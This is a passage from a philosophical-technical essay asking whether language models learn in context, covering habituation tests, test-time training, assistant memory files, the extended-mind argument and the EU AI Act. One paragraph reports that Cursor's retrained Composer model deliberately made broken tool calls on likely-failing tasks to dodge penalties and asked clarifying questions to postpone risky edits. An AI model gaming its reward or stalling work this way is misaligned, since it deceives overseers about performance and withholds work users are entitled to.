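Even animals with neurons can be hard to condition. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that researchers paired weak ultraviolet light with shocks in 18 worms of a species used in well-known early studies and found no increase in responses.

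Larger language models pass these controls much more easily than cells do. Random labels are close to a truly random control, because the sentences and labels still appear but neither predicts the other. The largest LLaMA-2 model that Kossen and colleagues tested passes this control. Some models in Min and colleagues' experiments did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones, so they show no sign of having learned the pairing.

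The same control is useful for tests modeled directly on conditioning. In one type of item, Qin and colleagues pair a phrase with a user's complaint about long answers, then check whether the phrase alone makes the model answer briefly. A model that answered briefly after any complaint would also pass. A control dialogue could contain the same phrase and complaints, but at unrelated points.

### Habituation in a prompt

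No published study seems to have run the standard tests for habituation, including dishabituation, on a language model. Such a study could use a model that reads a machine's log and answers "alert" or "ignore" after each line. The prompt might repeat "pump 3 vibrating" forty times with no consequence. The table applies the main criteria to this case.

| Criterion | What the experimenter would look for | Does a model meet it? |
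|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | Fewer alerts, or less surprise, at the fortieth copy than at the first | Yes for surprise; unknown for alerts |
| Spontaneous recovery | Alerts return after a pause | Makes no sense for clock time; doubtful for filler text |
| Stimulus specificity | A new line, such as "valve 2 leaking", still gets an alert | Probably |
| Dishabituation | "Pump 3 vibrating" gets an alert again after a line about a fire | Unknown |
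| Sensitivity to frequency | A faster decline when the copies are closer together | Makes sense only if amount of text replaces time |
| Sensitivity to intensity | A faster decline for milder stimuli | Makes sense only if severity of wording counts as intensity |
| Faster decline in a second series | Fewer copies needed the second time | Possible within a context; no once the context is cleared |
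| Long-term habituation | The decline lasts for hours or weeks | Only if the software keeps the context |

Whether a model meets even the first criterion depends on what counts as the response. Induction heads lower the model's prediction error on repeated text, but they also make it more likely to copy that text. If its earlier answers are in the prompt, a model that has written "alert" ten times may become more likely to write it again, which is the opposite of habituation. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) deals with an extreme case, in which base models repeat the same text over and over. It stops the loops with a penalty on recently used words, which it calls "habituation". The software that picks the words applies this penalty, so it doesn't show that the network habituates.

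Fatigue isn't a concern, because a transformer does the same kind of calculation for the fortieth line as for the first. Specificity still matters, because a model might become less responsive to everything in a long log.

Spontaneous recovery is the hardest criterion to apply. Nothing happens in a transformer between one input and the next, so a conversation resumed after a month continues as it would have after a second. Unrelated text could substitute for time, but Smart and colleagues point out that, by design, a transformer's dependence on its context doesn't fade with distance, so the response might not return.

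Clearing the context would restore the alerts, but only because someone intervened. Smart and colleagues describe a similar problem with nickel oxide, whose response to repeated pulses of hydrogen declines. In one experiment the response recovered only after a pulse of ozone, and they distinguish this from spontaneous recovery. By their standard, a model that stopped giving alerts and never started again would not have habituated, because it retained the change. But retaining a change is a strange reason to deny that the model had learned.

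Ginsburg and Jablonka's account is easier to satisfy. It requires encoding, storage and retrieval, and a model processing the foo/bar prompt does all three. The model encodes the demonstrations as keys and values, stores them in the cache until the software clears it, and retrieves them through attention.

### Is there a double standard?

If a single cell can learn something for only a few hours, it seems unfair to deny that a model can learn because its context is temporary. Biologists do require some persistence. Gershman and colleagues define learning as a persistent and adaptive change in behavior, and Abramson and Chicas-Mosier exclude temporary fluctuations. But Gelber's *Paramecium* kept their response for 3 hours in one study and up to 12 in another, and nobody in that dispute thought this was too short. Gelber pointed out that the cells can reproduce twice in three hours. Software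 can easily keep a model's context for longer than the cells kept their response.

The better reply is that the cell itself has changed. *Stentor*'s memory involves modified proteins, and Rajan and colleagues found that daughter cells can keep the memory after the cell divides. Drugs that block the production of new proteins made the cells habituate faster and remember longer, which suggests that forgetting is an active process. A *Stentor* carries the effects of earlier taps within itself, whereas a language model needs software to supply the earlier text or the cache.

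This difference is real but less sharp in the slime mold. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* describes evidence that a habituated mold takes up and retains the repellent. If so, part of its memory is the stimulus itself, much as a model's context contains the demonstrations. The study's own hypothesis is that the memory also depends on the network of tubes inside the mold, because disrupting the tubes after training changed the habituated behavior.

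The mold carries the quinine with it to the next bridge, wherever the quinine is stored. A language model's cache affects only its own conversation, while the same network may be answering thousands of other people. The reply is therefore evidence against the claim that the network has learned, but it doesn't show that the network and its cache together have learned nothing.

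## Making the change last: training during use and stored memory

If in-context learning falls short of learning in the psychological sense mainly because the change disappears with the context, engineers have several ways to make the change last. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that her daughter is allergic to sesame. On Friday, in a new conversation, she asks for a sandwich filling for her daughter's school lunch. If the assistant suggests hummus, which normally contains sesame paste, it isn't using what she told it. That information could be kept in the old conversation, in a note, or in the model's weights.

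### One fact in three places

The simplest way to keep the fact is to go back to Monday's conversation and ask there. The sentence is still in the text, so the model can attend to it. Hiding the sentence from attention doesn't fully remove it because, as *When Thoughts Become Memory* explains, every later cache entry already contains some of its information. The software has to recompute all those entries to clear the sentence from the cache completely.

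The second route is stored memory. The model or the software around it writes "daughter allergic to sesame" in a file and adds that line to the context of later conversations, so the text is the only thing that lasts from Monday's conversation to Friday's.

The third route is to train the model on the conversation. One remark among billions may leave no usable trace of the fact, and any trace it does leave is spread over many weights and mixed with the effects of the rest of the training data. Deleting the conversation doesn't undo the training. Anthropic tells users that it will leave a deleted chat out of future training, but that the data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

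| | Context | Memory file | Weights, if the company keeps the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | The sentence, with its keys and values | A short note in words | Small changes to many weights |
| Where | In the conversation and its cache | On a server or the user's computer | In the network itself |
| For how long | As long as the software keeps the conversation | Until someone deletes or rewrites the note | Until later training overwrites it or the company retires the model |
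| What deletion undoes | Everything, if the software rebuilds the cache | Later use of the note, but not the original conversation | Only future training on the sentence |

### Training on the prompt

A weight change need not last longer than a prompt. In test-time training, software updates some of a model's weights on the input the model is processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, introduce their version with a transformer that has no attention at all. Such a network predicts each token from only the token before it. To give it a memory, the software trains it on the prompt as it reads, with a step of gradient descent after each prediction:

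$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here *W*ₜ is the weights after step *t*, *ℓ*ₜ is the loss on that prediction, and *η* is the step size. By the end of the prompt, the weights contain information about earlier tokens that the network can no longer access directly.

This works poorly with weights from ordinary pretraining, which makes a network good at predicting as it is but doesn't prepare it to improve through further training. Tandon and colleagues therefore changed the pretraining. They treated each training text as a prompt, let the network update its weights while reading, and measured its loss along the way. They then adjusted the *starting* weights to reduce that loss. Brown and colleagues also described GPT-3 as having an inner and an outer loop, but here the inner loop is gradient descent by design. After this pretraining, the network without attention predicted texts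 of 128 tokens almost as well as one with full attention.

The full-sized version restores attention, but only over the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. It updates the weights once per thousand tokens, because updating after every token is slow and unstable. The updates change only the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks has one feedforward layer that changes and a second that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

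With three billion weights, this model predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. At that length it also processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at recalling single facts. The transformer with full attention found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text 99% of the time, while the test-time-trained model found it 6% of the time.

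The scores at other lengths suggest that the updated weights contributed nothing to recall. The model found the key 46% of the time in texts of 16,000 tokens, 24% in 32,000 and 13% in 64,000. Its attention covers the last half, quarter and eighth of those texts, so it apparently found the key only when the key fell within that span. A model with the same attention window and no test-time training did about as well. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant. A passing remark about sesame in a long conversation about something else could easily be one.

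The updates don't carry over to the next text, either, because each text begins from the same starting weights. This resetting is a design choice. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot-control study in which researchers let the updates accumulate over a video stream, which improved performance much more than resetting them did.

A method from June 2026 discards its changes even sooner. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, start from released language models and give them some further pretraining. In use, the model first reads the prompt as usual. At selected feedforward layers, the software records the activations *z*ₜ that enter the layer's last weight matrix *W*, and the vector *h*ₜ₊₁ that enters the layer at the next position. It then looks for a small change to *W* that makes the layer's output anticipate the next position's vector:

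$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \sum_{t}\big\lVert P\,h_{t+1}-(W+\Delta W)\,z_t\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

*P* is a matrix learned during the further pretraining, and *λ* sets how strongly the method penalizes large changes. This is ridge regression again, so a single calculation solves it. The model keeps its full attention and its cache, and the weight change adds to them. The method raised the average score of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights by 3.9 points on RULER, a set of long-text tests, and its score on questions about long real documents by 5.6 points.

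After each answer, the software restores the original weights. Unlike the implicit updates that Dherin and colleagues derived, this weight change is stored in the computer's memory, but it may disappear while the prompt that produced it is still in use. A change in the weights therefore need not last, and a psychologist who requires permanence has no reason to prefer this one to a cache.

### Memories that update at different rates

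Update rates are central to *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which describes a neural network as a set of memories that each compress their own stream of data and update at their own rate. An ordinary transformer in use has only the two extreme rates. Attention takes in every new token, which the paper calls an infinite rate, while the feedforward layers have a rate of zero because their weights stopped changing when training ended.

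Nothing passes from the fast memory to the slow one. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. In the lunch example, the model never adds the remark about sesame to what it learned in pretraining.

They treat pretraining as in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. They also count test-time training as in-context learning, because what the model gains "does not persist once the current context is removed". They borrow their definitions from neuropsychology, where a memory is a neural update caused by an input and learning is the process of acquiring useful memory. Their account is close to the structural definition, and it makes persistence a matter of degree. But "in-context learning" then covers nearly everything a network does, so the term no longer identifies the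 phenomenon that made people ask whether it was learning.

To reduce forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues propose a chain of feedforward layers that update at different intervals. For example, one layer might update every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand and a third every ten million. The sesame remark would soon affect the first layer, and later text might overwrite it there the same day. The slower layers could still hold some trace of it, and in some versions they could pass it back by influencing the fast layer's starting weights. In another version, the fast layers reset whenever their context ends, which erases what they learned from it. Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this plan and report promising results in continual learning, which means learning new things over time without losing old ones.

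### Storing a fact and being able to use it

Storing a fact in the weights has limited value if the model can use it only in the form it learned. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that require "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that more data didn't help. A small GPT-3 model trained on 40,000 documents did well in the trained direction but did worse than guessing in the reverse direction.

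In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, the model had to choose the right name for a description from four options. It scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to choose other names that it had been trained to produce. With the documents in context, it was almost always right.

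The advantage of context was smaller, or depended on the type of question, in their other tests:

- With invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", context still beat fine-tuning on reversals, but by less.
- With syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp), fine-tuning did better than chance and context did much better again.
- In a large network of facts about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. Context was moderately better overall.
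- When the training documents gave only one fact about a category (what larger category it belonged to), context gave hardly any advantage.

So a model with the allergy in its context would probably rule out hummus, while one only fine-tuned on the sentence might repeat the fact when asked and still suggest hummus. This prediction extrapolates from syllogisms to a sandwich recipe.

A formula from *When Thoughts Become Memory* helps to locate the problem. It measures how many bits a memory *Z* saves in predicting an answer *Q*, whether *Z* is a cache or a set of fine-tuned weights:

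$$\text{expected gain}=\underbrace{I(Q;Z)}_{\text{information stored}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,p_0)}_{\text{prior repair}}-\text{decoding loss}$$

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations about what answers look like, which is why randomly labeled demonstrations can still help. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its memory allows. A model that can complete "Daphne Barrington is" must have stored the link to the film, so its failure on the reversed question looks like decoding loss.

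*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Retrieval depends on a state that the context puts the model in, and training on a fact produces this state only for the form in which the model saw the fact. Letting the model reason before it answers also helps somewhat. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), fine-tuned models failed on strict reversals even with several attempts. Models trained to think first got some right, and they could check a candidate name by recalling its description, the direction they were trained on. Putting the documents in context still worked best.

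Soderstrom and Bjork define learning by retention and transfer together. In these results, fine-tuning produces retention but limited transfer, while information given in context transfers better but is not retained after the context is cleared.

Lampinen and colleagues combined them by having the model read the documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then fine-tuning it on both these and the originals. This often worked better than context alone. But the 2026 successor found that adding such inferences to the training data didn't help at all with new structures of knowledge.

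In context distillation, a related method, engineers collect a model's answers with a certain prompt in place, then train it to give the same answers without the prompt. A self-editing model writes its own training examples from new material, and software trains it on them. For the lunch planner, either method could use sesame-free recipes that the model wrote while the note was in its context. If the training worked and the company kept the new weights, in-context learning would have led to an enduring change.

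### What deployed assistants do

In late 2026, the companies' own documents mostly describe memory as stored notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can save details that a user asks it to remember, draw on past chats and keep a summary that it continually updates. It looks for relevant material when that is likely to help, rather than searching the whole history for every response.

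Deletion can take several steps, because saved memories are separate from the chats they came from. To remove the sesame fact, the user would have to delete the saved memory, Monday's chat, and any file or connected app that mentions it. OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place, which a psychologist would call a change in performance with the memory intact.

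Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the coding agent Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context, then loads two kinds of file. The user writes the first kind, which contains instructions such as how to format code. Claude writes the second, called auto memory, to record things like build commands, solutions to bugs and the user's corrections. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory load at the start. Developers can add similar memory to their own products with Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets the model create, read, update and delete files.

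Anthropic says that auto memory "lets Claude learn from your corrections", but also that Claude treats both kinds of file as context and may not follow them. Claude is less likely to follow long files, and if two instructions conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. Stored notes therefore have the same weaknesses as other text in a prompt.

Some companies do update a deployed model's weights from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and checks the result for regressions. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison test on real users, edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer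 dissatisfied replies.

Composer also picked up bad habits. Cursor at first threw out any example where the model called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call on a difficult task avoided a penalty. After training, the model deliberately made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. These habits fully meet Kimble's definition, because rewarded practice produced a lasting change in what the model tended to do.

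But Composer's users share the same weights, so the training captures what works for many people and would be a poor way to store one family's allergy. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations.

### Does reading notes again count?

Training meets the enduring-change definition if the company keeps the new weights and the model's behavior changes as a result. Test-time training that restores the old weights doesn't meet it, and on the usual reading of the definition, neither does the context alone. The memory file is harder to classify because it can change the assistant's behavior for years without changing the network.

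*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a memory system of this kind as "simply designed to read selected notes". That accurately describes what the network does. Each reading is a new case of in-context learning from a one-line prompt, so when the network reads the line about sesame on the hundredth Friday, it has gained nothing from the previous 99 readings. A babysitter who read the same note every week would soon know it by heart, and even *Stentor* habituates faster the second time.

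The assistant as a whole has both retention and transfer, which neither a cleared context nor simple fine-tuning reliably provides. It avoids hummus on Friday because of what the user said on Monday, and would otherwise have suggested it. Since the note works as context, the assistant can also apply the fact to foods that nobody mentioned. It also meets Domjan's definition if the file is part of the mechanism that produces its behavior, which depends on where one draws the boundary of the learner.

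One could object that a memory file is like a note on the fridge, which changes what the babysitter cooks without the kitchen having learned anything. The comparison fits best when the user writes the file. Her instructions are then more like something a person is told, which De Houwer and colleagues would still count as a possible source of learning. The comparison fits less well when the assistant decides what to write down, looks it up at the right moment and corrects it later.

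Correction matters because it lets a second exposure build on the first, as it did for the children who heard "chromium" again after ten weeks. If the user reports in March that her daughter has outgrown the allergy, the assistant can replace the note and suggest hummus the following Friday. The file would then reflect both conversations, though neither would have changed the network's weights.

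## What the learner would be: network, system or character

People would naturally say that the assistant learned about the change when it replaced its note about sesame. The learner could be the network, the network together with its file, or the helpful assistant that the user seems to be talking to, which may be only a role that the network plays. A skeptic can argue that none of these is a learner.

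### The fixed-function argument

The skeptic's strongest argument is that the weights are frozen. After training, the network computes one fixed function from text to probabilities, so the three demonstrations change its input but not the function. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 and 9 for 2 + 3 + 4 hasn't learned anything from the extra number. To learn, the network would have to start answering the same input differently, which it never does while its weights are frozen.

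*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) relies on a similar premise. A deployed model is static, so a lookup table could have exactly the same input-output function. Hoel contrasts such models with plastic networks, which keep changing as they run. He concludes that current models aren't conscious, but someone who thinks a lookup table can't learn could make a similar argument about learning.

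But any system with an internal state fits the skeptic's description. A rat's behavior tomorrow depends on its state at birth, the laws of nature and everything that has happened to it since. The first two are fixed, so its behavior (or the probability of each thing it might do) is a fixed function of its history. The same is true of a human brain. Yet nobody concludes that a rat that freezes at a tone has learned nothing and has merely had a longer input than other rats. The argument would also imply that pretraining isn't learning, because a network's predictions are a fixed function of its starting weights, the training procedure, the training data and the current text.

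We say that the rat learned because we treat the tone as the stimulus and the earlier shocks as something that changed the rat. We can divide a prompt in the same way. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, show that a text-generating transformer is formally a kind of recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a state forward. The state is the key-value cache *C*. In simplified form, each step is

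$$(p_t,\,C_t)=f_W(x_t,\,C_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the new token, *p*ₜ the prediction and *W* the weights. The weights stay fixed, but the response to a token depends on the cache. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$p_t=F_W(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

which is the skeptic's function of the whole prompt. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the mathematics can't tell us which one to use.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a small experiment relevant to the skeptic's suspicion that the cache is just the text in another form. They gave Qwen 3, with 32 billion weights, a conversation in which the model had drifted into speaking as a conscious being. They then altered the cached activations for its earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language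 model" every time with the altered one. The weights and the text were the same, so the difference must have come from the cache. In normal use, however, nobody edits the cache, and the weights and text together determine its contents.

### A fresh copy and a thousand conversations

Suppose that after the three foo/bar demonstrations, the software moves the conversation to another server running the same weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the usual practice is to rebuild the cache there from the transcript, because storing and transferring the original takes a lot of resources. The new cache differs from the original only by small rounding errors, and the model on the new server answers "foo".

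The copy processes the demonstrations too, so it gets the same lesson as the original. This is a reply to a skeptic who could say that the copy only received an input and was taught nothing, so the same must be true of the original. If a student's notes let her twin pick up a rule in a minute, the student still learned it. The case does show that the learner isn't a particular piece of hardware. One conversation can run on several servers, and one chip can process many conversations at once.

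Handing the transcript to a *different* model is more revealing. The new model can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Claude writing a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude began the line, its activations represented "rabbit" as the last word. A model that took over after "His hunger" would have all the text but might end the line with "habit". Similarly, a weaker model that took over the foo/bar conversation might answer at random. It would have the whole transcript but not the ability, so what the first model gained can't be just the transcript.

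Suppose that 500 users teach the model that "foo" goes with pleasant sentences while another 500 teach it the reverse, and the model follows the right rule in each conversation. If the network is the learner, it has learned two contradictory rules at once. People can similarly learn that "football" means one game in London and another in Chicago. But a person who knows both facts can compare them, whereas no single state of the network contains both rules. Neither rule affects the model's response to a new user who types only the fourth line.

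The skeptic can describe this case as a thousand inputs to one function, and someone who thinks the model learns can describe it equally well as a thousand states. But whoever chooses the second description has to give up the claim that the *network* learned. Likewise, if researchers trained a thousand cloned rats on contradictory rules, nobody would look for the rules in their shared genome.

### The network and its notebook

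The network alone does not change during in-context learning, but the network together with its cache does. Counting the cache as part of the learner requires few philosophical assumptions, because attention depends on the cache's contents. Counting a memory file is more controversial.

The best-known argument for doing so is in Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto with an identical body but "51st Street" in his notebook would walk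 to 51st Street. The Qwen experiment has the same structure, with the network in place of the body and the cache in place of the notebook.

"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make the case of Otto and his notebook convincing. He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, can consult it easily, automatically trusts what it contains, and consciously accepted each entry in the past. The paper leaves open whether the last feature is necessary. An assistant's memory file only partly meets these conditions. Software can load the file at the start of every conversation, which meets the first two. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow its notes, so trust isn't automatic, and it is unclear whether a model can consciously accept anything.

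One objection is that Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes what is in dispute. If Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them is moving within that system. Another objection is that someone could take the notebook away. They reply that Inga's memory isn't perfectly safe either, since a surgeon could interfere with it or she could drink too much. Gertler, a critic of their argument, considers its claim about particular beliefs more contentious than its claim that a tool such as a calculator can be part of someone's thinking.

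Critics also argue that written words have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. This objection applies to a note in English but much less clearly to a cache, which no person reads. A third objection is that Otto's brain still decides what to write and when to look. In an assistant, the network has that role, but the network doesn't change.

Another problem with using the example here is that it concerns belief, not learning. Clark and Chalmers write of Otto, "When he learns new information, he writes it down." On a natural reading, Otto learns the address first and the notebook only stores it. So even if they are right, their argument better supports counting the file as the assistant's memory than counting writing to it as learning.

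### Can a character learn?

Users usually feel that they are talking to someone who might thank them for a correction and promise to remember it, rather than to a network and a file. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe this apparent speaker as a character that the model plays. On their account, the model has no beliefs or goals of its own behind the character, and its behaviour is role play "all the way down". They are writing mainly about base models, and say that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after further training.

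A game of twenty questions illustrates the difference between the character and the model. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally names an object, such as a teapot. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The character had an object in mind, but the model had not selected one.

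Learning can be fictional in the same way, so a character can appear to learn when the system doesn't. Suppose a user asks a model to play a slow pupil who understands the foo/bar rule only after the fifth example. The pupil gets the fourth sentence wrong and later says that it now makes sense, although the system may have been able to apply the rule from the start. The reverse can also happen. If the user asks for a villager who has said "foo" since childhood, the villager already knows the word, but the system has only just got it from the prompt.

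Role play can't explain away correct answers to new sentences. An actor can play a chess champion by following a script, but to win unscripted games the actor has to be able to play chess. Likewise, if a character labels new sentences correctly, something must have picked up the rule. The twenty-questions test also gives a different result here. A model that can reliably apply the rule will answer "foo" however often the user regenerates the answer, so the demonstrations have settled the rule, whereas nothing had settled the object in twenty questions. Berger and Dung (2026) warn in *Mask or Mind?* that role play is inherently hard to distinguish from intentional behavior. That is a serious problem for claims about what a model wants, but a smaller one for claims about whether anything has acquired a rule.

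Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character itself can have a mind. They compare it with a ruthless queen whom Roberta plays in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The other player can predict the queen's behavior from her apparent desires, but he can predict it at least as well from what Roberta wants and believes, so he doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind too. In their view, a language model has no coherent psychology of its own from which to predict the character's behavior, so the best predictions come from attributing beliefs to the character.

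On this account, a character's experiences can also build on each other. If a user scolds an assistant for being condescending, it may apologize more readily later, and Keeling and Street treat this as a real connection between mental states. Their case depends on the view, which they don't defend, that having mental states just means behaving in ways that can be predicted efficiently by attributing those states. The slow pupil is a problem even on that view, because the pupil's mistakes are easiest to predict from the user's instructions.

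A result from Beckmann and Butlin raises a different difficulty. They tracked an activation pattern associated with the assistant character in Qwen 3. While the model processed the user's messages, the pattern was nearly the same whether or not they had forced the model to stay in character in its replies. The character therefore seems to be active only while the model is writing. Demonstrations usually come in the user's message, so the character would be absent while the model processes them. Beckmann and Butlin describe this possibility as "the persona speaks but the model listens", but they prefer the view that the character is still present because the model is ready to resume it. The experiment was preliminary and used one conversation with one model.

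In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to something less fictional than a character, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a "thread", a series of running copies, each receiving the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers compares threads to the employees in the television series *Severance*, whose work and home selves have separate memories. A work self can learn the office rules while the home self knows nothing of them, and a thread could learn foo/bar in much the same sense.

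Such an entity can be real without having hardware of its own. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which exists even though many machines run it. But being real and keeping information isn't obviously enough for learning, since few people would say that a shopping cart learns about the items it stores. Chalmers also speaks only of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a believer, and he grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. If threads learn only in a similarly weak sense, the skeptic has little to object to.

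### Is the choice only a convention?

The functional definition, based on changed responses, and the structural definition, based on changed properties, give different results for the three candidates.

| Candidate | Functional definition | Structural definition |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Yes if the stimulus is only the last line, no if it is the whole prompt | No, because the weights are the same |
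| Network with its context and stores | Yes, once its answers change | Yes, even if nobody asks a question |
| Character | Yes, if its answers depend on the labels and not just on a script | Only if it has properties apart from those of the system |

Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single correct way to individuate minds in language models. They note Shanahan's suggestion in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that even the "I" in a model's output may refer to different things in different contexts. Which definition of the learner is useful depends on the question. Someone predicting what a new user will see can look at the network, but predicting the next answer in a conversation means including the cache, and making an assistant forget a user's allergy means including its files.

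Some choices of boundary are still better than others. Clark and Chalmers deny that theirs is merely a decision about words, because a broader notion of belief explains more of what people do. The boundary also has to stay the same throughout an argument. If a company says its model learns from users and means the network, it can't use improvements within one conversation as evidence. A skeptic also changes the boundary to suit the conclusion by counting a rat's past as part of what made the rat, but a model's past as part of its input.

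For the foo/bar prompt, the best candidate for the learner is the network as it runs on one conversation, including its cache. It lacks the pairing before the demonstrations and has it afterward, and it can contain one rule while the same network running on another conversation contains the opposite rule. Still, it is a strange learner, because it starts with a command of English, may pick up a single rule, and ceases to exist when the software clears the cache.

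## Learning after deployment in AI law and standards

A regulator who approves a product needs to know whether it will still be the same product a year later. This is harder to know for AI systems, because some change during use. Lawmakers and standards bodies have had to decide which changes matter, and several of their texts use the word "learn". The main provisions don't mention prompts, caches or saved notes, so applying them to a language model takes some interpretation.

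Suppose a vendor sells retailers an assistant with frozen weights that ranks applicants for shop jobs. In one conversation, a recruiter corrects three of its rankings, each time moving an applicant with shop experience above one with a degree, and the assistant then ranks a fourth pair the same way. In the next conversation it goes back to its old rankings, unless it has a memory feature, in which case it saves the note "prefers shop experience to degrees" and reads it before every later ranking.

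### Adaptiveness in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Under Article 3, an AI system runs on machines, has some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which Recital 12, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the new text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the definition. Nor does the *Recital 12* page on euaiact.com, which its editors checked against the EU's official database, show any change to the recital.

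The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs, which is a rough test. As with the fixed-function argument, the result of the test depends on what counts as the input. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

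The assistant has adapted if the input is only the fourth pair of applicants, but not if it is the whole conversation. Article 3 supports counting the whole conversation. It defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, and training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". The recruiter's three corrections are input data, and they aren't training data because they don't change any weights. The vendor could therefore argue that the assistant without a memory doesn't adapt at all.

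Other wording in the guidelines, however, seems to cover in-context learning. The Commission describes a system's self-learning ability as a capacity to learn automatically, discover new patterns or find relationships in data "beyond what it was initially trained on". This fairly describes what Kossen and colleagues' models did with the private messages, although the models' weights were frozen.

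The case for adaptiveness is stronger when the assistant has a memory. The recruiter can upload the same two applications in January and March and get opposite rankings because of a note the assistant wrote in February. The Act's definition covers systems, not just networks, and the Commission counts memory and storage devices among a system's components. It would therefore be odd to treat a note the system wrote and stored as input data from outside it, even though the network reads the note as text.

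This part of the definition makes no difference to the vendor. Because of the word "may", a system can be an AI system without being adaptive. The Commission states this, and law firms read the definition the same way, including Orrick in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). Both assistants fall under the Act because they infer rankings from applications. Some duties do not depend on learning. For example, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that since August 2026 providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

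The Commission also uses "learn" more loosely than psychologists do. It writes that expert systems, an older kind of program, learn from the rules that human experts encode in them. De Houwer and Hughes would call that programming. But the guidelines exclude from the definition some systems that speed up or approximate methods such as linear regression, even though fitting a line to data is a standard example of machine learning. The Commission aims to separate AI from simpler software for one law, and whether something learns is only loosely related to that.

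### High-risk systems that continue to learn

The distinction matters more in practice for high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules will apply to recruitment systems from December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028.

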